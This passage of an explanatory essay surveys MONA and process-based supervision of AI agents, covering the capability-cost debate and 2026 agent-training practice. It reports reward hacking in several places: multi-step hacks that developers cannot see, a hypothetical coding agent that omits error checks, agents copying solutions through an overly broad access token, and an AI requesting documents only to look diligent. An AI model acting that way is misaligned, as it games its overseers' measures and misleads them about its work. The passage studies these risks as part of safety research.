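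Farquhar and colleagues note that an agent trained with MONA could still carry out familiar strategies faster and on a larger scale than people can, or devise new ones and explain why they would work. But the agent loses strategies that nobody can justify in terms the overseer can check. AlphaGo's move 37 may be an example, because the case for it may rest on a vast number of possible continuations and a neural network's estimates of who is ahead in each.

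An overseer could check move 37 with a modern Go program, but the program would have learned from the results of games, so its advice would bring outcomes into the approval. This would be harmless in Go, where the rules define winning exactly, but for the same reason developers of a Go program have little need for process supervision. In a task with an imperfect measure of success, an incomprehensible strategy with an excellent score could be a real discovery like move 37 or a hack, and the overseer might have no way to tell. Farquhar and colleagues knowingly give up incomprehensible plans that happen to be very good, and consider this a worthwhile trade for sufficiently superhuman systems.

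### Byrnes's case for a prohibitive tax

Byrnes defines the tax as the difference in power between the AIs built by two teams, one that must use process-based supervision and one that may train its AI however it likes. In 2023 he thought the tax might be zero or even negative for the systems of the time, but he expected it to become very large as AI approached the ability to transform the world. He thought it might even be infinite, meaning that an AI trained with process-based supervision could not accomplish anything significant.

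Byrnes argues that this training rewards the AI only for how its next proposal would look in an audit, so only the auditor has a stake in whether the project succeeds. But the auditor has not been doing the work. Byrnes imagines that an AI designing an airplane proposes asking the bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This may be an excellent question, but the auditor would need a deep understanding of the design, aerospace engineering and metallurgy to know that.

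To steer the AI, the auditor must pick out the one proposal that advances the project from 1,000 or 1,000,000 that resemble it, which takes more than recognizing a good proposal as reasonable. Suppose she always accepts the useful proposal and mistakenly accepts 1% of the others. She would accept about 11 of the 1,000 proposals, or about 10,000 of the million, and only one of those she accepted would be useful in either case. Byrnes therefore expects the project to go worse than if the auditor ran it herself, unless each audit repeats a substantial part of the work done so far.

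Byrnes sees a particular problem with steps meant to gather information. In his example of the lidar project, the AI reports that it is unsure how to calculate the legal intensity limit for certain laser pulses and proposes buying the official safety standard for $225. The AI may already know the answer and be requesting the document only because the request looks diligent. The auditor can check whether she would be uncertain herself, but she and the AI may know different things. Without a way to read the AI's knowledge from its internal workings, training can only reward requests for looking as if they would resolve its uncertainty. Byrnes expects this handicap to be severe because he considers learning what one does not know central to getting things done.

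The argument is strongest for an AI that must learn from the audits alone which proposals are useful. A language model has already learned from human writing what engineers tend to ask and when they look things up. If the auditor cannot tell a useful question from a merely plausible one, myopic training favors neither, so the model may keep its useful habits. Byrnes's caveat about language models applies here too.

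### When judging is easier than producing

Process supervision can still make an agent better than its overseer at a task if judging good work is easier than producing it. Shah relies on this when he argues that training on evaluations can increase capability. One commenter on the blog post asked whether MONA agents would outperform an overseer that chose the actions itself. The agents might only learn to copy the overseer's choices, or to propose impressive but useless actions.

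Shah pointed to the programming and loan experiments, in which the models' true performance rose above its starting level during MONA training. In the loan task, the overseer was a frozen copy of the starting model, so the agent ended up better than its overseer. However, some of the feedback, such as whether a loan decision matched the label, did not come from the overseer. In the programming task, the researchers had told the agent, but not the grader, to be a bad programmer. The experiments show that MONA can raise performance, but not how much of the gain came from the overseer's judgment.

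In Byrnes's examples, judging is harder than producing because the AI knows the project and the auditor does not. Another commenter thought that MONA might match the best ordinary RL where good ideas are easy to recognize, but would be worthless where they are harder to judge than to generate. It therefore matters how far AI assistance can make hard-to-judge tasks easy to judge. In the airplane example, an assistant that had read the project files could show the auditor which calculation depends on the tempering temperature. This would repeat some of the work, as Byrnes predicted, but a machine could do it far more cheaply than a person.

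Better audits thus recover lost strategies, but each judgment takes more work. MONA allows the overseer to spend thousands of hours researching the consequences of a single action, as long as nobody checks what the action actually does. Byrnes agrees that thorough audits with AI help would reduce the loss, but doubts they would eliminate it. In February 2025, Shah said that training models to debate did not yet work, but gave better than even odds of decent results on some language task by the end of that year. He also suggested combining MONA with AI-assisted oversight on a hard, multi-step task with no reliable measure of success.

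Shah would also let an overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action. In the lidar example, the overseer could then check whether the $225 document contains the calculation, but not whether the AI already knew it. Shah expected that an agent trained on approval could be useful even without this extra information. He took no position on how such an agent would compare with one trained on outcomes.

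For some tasks, there is no outcome-trained system to compare a process-supervised one with. Ought contrasted predicting a vaccine's effects over decades with predicting what will happen in the next 30 minutes. Developers can easily collect outcomes for the short forecast, as they can for keeping people watching videos or persuading them in brief conversations. They cannot do so for the long forecast, or for much policy work and AI safety research. If developers could train only on outcomes, AI might therefore become good at persuasion well before it became good at helping people make wise decisions. Where outcomes are hard to collect, process supervision could add capability, provided that overseers can judge the steps.

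### Whether to pay before the danger is visible

In February 2025, Shah argued online with Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, about whether AI companies should accept this loss of capability. Open Philanthropy had just published a list of safety research it wanted to fund, and Shah was disappointed that so little of it concerned building AI that does what its developers intend. He wanted to see projects such as making MONA competitive.

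Roger doubted that such work would help, because companies would adopt a method anyway if it made models more useful, and otherwise the evidence that it reduced risk would be too weak to persuade them. Shah agreed that companies had no reason to use MONA yet. He thought that they could put it into production almost immediately, but that simpler methods were aligning models well enough and MONA would make models somewhat less capable, though nobody knew by how much.

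They disagreed mainly about hacks that play out over many steps and developers cannot see. Roger guessed that these would not occur in the models that companies would use to speed up safety research roughly twentyfold. He would rather companies spent their safety budget on other measures, such as using weaker models where possible, or on precautions that limit the harm an untrustworthy model could do. He would change his advice if MONA reduced capability only a tiny amount and there were decent evidence of catastrophic invisible hacks that it prevents.

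Shah answered that developers could benefit from MONA without noticing the hack. Suppose ordinary RL teaches a coding agent to leave out error checks because the program then runs faster. Errors appear months later, and the developers attribute them to the difficulty of anticipating everything. If they trained another agent with MONA, they might find that its code had far fewer bugs, even if they never learned why. Roger found this plausible and thought it would become much more likely once long-term optimization had caused failures in real products. Until then, companies might patch each failure without realizing that many had the same cause.

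They also differed on whether research could wait. Roger expected that a company that needed process-based rewards would do whatever seemed sensible in its own setting and would learn little from experiments on simple tasks. Shah thought a company's first attempt would go badly if nobody had practiced beforehand. He thought the biggest open question by far was how to provide approval that leads to good performance, and he did not think anyone had tried to answer it.

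Nobody appears to have published evidence since then that meets Roger's conditions. Zheng and colleagues found in 2026 that agents often combine two weaknesses to cheat, which makes multi-step hacks seem less speculative, but reviewers could see those hacks in the records. Nor has anyone measured how much capability language agents lose on long tasks when trained with MONA. The case for research on approval is therefore stronger than the case for using MONA in products now.

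### A forecast of entrenchment

In 2022, Ought predicted that developers would find outcome-based training hard to abandon once they had adopted it. They might start with a system whose parts have clear roles, then adjust all the parts to improve the system's measured performance. Performance would improve, but the parts would soon lose those clear roles. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end had already replaced more structured ones. Ought also thought that DeepMind and OpenAI had better infrastructure for training on outcomes than for collecting feedback on process, and a research culture that favored outcome-based training even where it worked less well.

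Process-based systems might also sustain themselves, but less reliably. Ought imagined a system that reviews proposed changes to itself and rejects any that would improve a score by making its parts harder to understand. A commenter asked why anyone under strong pressure to improve the score would build in such a rule. He thought reusing parts was a more promising way to sustain these systems. For example, many robots can use the same general-purpose vision network, so building a robot arm from standard parts may be cheaper than training one end to end.

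Ought thought it was undecided which approach would prevail overall, but it expected strong pressure to eventually optimize most systems for overall measures. Reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, support this expectation. The best-documented early example is R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to solve mathematics, programming and logic problems and described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for the required format. On a 2024 mathematics competition for American high school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

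DeepSeek had also tried process reward models, and gave three reasons for abandoning them:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as a step.
- It is hard to determine whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from models may be unsatisfactory, and people cannot label enough steps by hand.
- A learned grader inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes computing power and complicates the whole process.

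DeepSeek still found process reward models good at ranking finished solutions, but decided that their benefits in large-scale RL did not justify the extra computation. This fits the experiments in which step graders chose well among fixed solutions but failed when models were trained on their scores. DeepSeek added that its failure did not show that the approach could not work.

These reasons count against learned step graders more than against myopic optimization. DeepSeek also avoided learned graders of final answers, because models can hack those too. A model that solves a problem without interacting with anything outside itself takes only one step under MONA's definition, so it cannot learn a multi-step hack in that training. MONA differs from ordinary RL only when a model acts, sees the result and acts again.

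DeepSeek had another reason for leaving the reasoning unconstrained. It suspected that reasoning patterns defined by humans would limit what a model could discover, a concern similar to the lesson of move 37. It did accept a slight loss in performance to make the reasoning easier to read. R1-Zero mixed languages within its chains of thought, so DeepSeek trained the later R1 model with a reward for the share of words in the intended language.

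Training on results that a program can check has since become standard, and Wang and colleagues treat it as one of three main paradigms, alongside training on human and AI ratings. Process-based training had few advocates to resist this trend. Some researchers recalled an earlier consensus in favor of it for safety reasons, but Shah disagreed, since he remembered five to ten supporters among Google DeepMind's thousands of employees. At OpenAI, the wish to keep training pressure off the chain of thought favored outcome rewards. Concern for safety therefore helped entrench outcome-based training, which Ought had not predicted.

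Shah still considered the question open in 2025. He saw signs that developers would extend outcome rewards to long tasks with unclear goals, but pointed out that reasoning models had existed for only about a year. DeepSeek reported that its approach depends on reliable checks and does not transfer well to tasks such as long-form writing, where correctness is more subjective.

### How developers train agents in 2026

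Kokotajlo asked in the comments on MONA why companies had not already adopted it if it worked. Shah declined to speculate in public because he works for one of them, but said that no leading company was competent enough to have already found every useful method. Leading companies publish few details of how they train agents, so the best evidence comes from open models and academic papers.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents the training of six open models. For the largest, the team trained separate versions for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions, then merged them. The model attempted each task 8 to 128 times, depending on the area, and a verifier scored each result. The training program compared each score with the average for that task and gave the same credit to everything the model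 wrote in that attempt, from its first thought to its last tool call. The team added a few process rules to this ordinary outcome supervision by penalizing attempts that contained malformed, invented or repeated tool calls.

The team also found a loophole. It had given its agents an access token so they could make more requests to GitHub, but the token mistakenly gave them access to the team's private files too, where they could find solutions to their tasks. If a verifier accepts a copied solution, this kind of training credits every action in the attempt, including the search for the answer.

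Research on agents often uses step rewards, but mainly to improve performance. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) adds a process reward model that grades a coding agent's intermediate steps against a rubric. It does this because an agent may take hundreds of steps, and the usual reward, which depends only on whether the final program passes its tests, gives little information about which steps helped.

Much of this denser feedback still comes from outcomes. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) tests two examples. GiGPO divides up the credit from the final reward more finely, while PPO uses a critic, a second network that learns to predict future reward. Both give more information about each step, but neither uses an overseer's judgment of whether the step was a good idea. The rubrics in *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* contain judgments, and the model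 that writes them is given only the task and the available tools, not what the agent did. But the training program combines the scores into one reward for the whole attempt, so an early action still gets credit for what follows.

Yang and colleagues provide a rare comparison of step signals and outcomes used separately and together. They trained three small language models on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as finding an object and heating it. The step signals came from a copy of the model that saw extra guidance during training, and they measured how much the guidance changed the likelihood of each word the agent wrote. TASPO, the researchers' own method, uses such signals only to divide the credit for the outcome among the actions. The table shows average success rates:

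| Model | Before training | Step signals only | Outcomes only | TASPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 21.9% | 28.1% | 74.2% | 86.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 32.8% | 78.9% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 12.5% | 14.1% | 39.1% | 66.5% |

The step signals were weak on their own but valuable when combined with outcomes, which helps explain why developers use both. The results do not measure how much capability is lost by using MONA, because the signals reflected what the model would have preferred to write with more information rather than an overseer's forecast of how useful an action would be.

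The tasks Ought had in mind are closer to those in *RubricEM* (2026), which trains agents to research open-ended questions and write long reports. No program can check such a report against an exact answer. The agent first writes a rubric for the task and uses it to guide its research, review and writing. Training assigns credit stage by stage. The aim is again better performance, and the paper reports that the skills carry over to short search questions. The paper also shows that, as Ought hoped, developers are willing to use structured judgments when they can't check outcomes.

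No published case from 2026 appears to show a developer training a released model on long tasks with rewards that were both myopic and free of outcome information. Chatbot training on ratings of single replies often meets both conditions, but it does not teach a model to carry out a long project. The training tasks Anthropic added for Mythos Preview also exclude task success from the reward, but they only discourage particular kinds of behavior and cannot teach the model to do the work.

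Among research methods, PRO-CUA seems to come closest to MONA, because its grader judges a computer-using agent's proposed actions without seeing their results. The two are very similar if the grader has not learned from outcomes and each action is rewarded only for its own grade. In this case, avoiding outcomes also made training cheaper, because it saved the expense of browser sessions.
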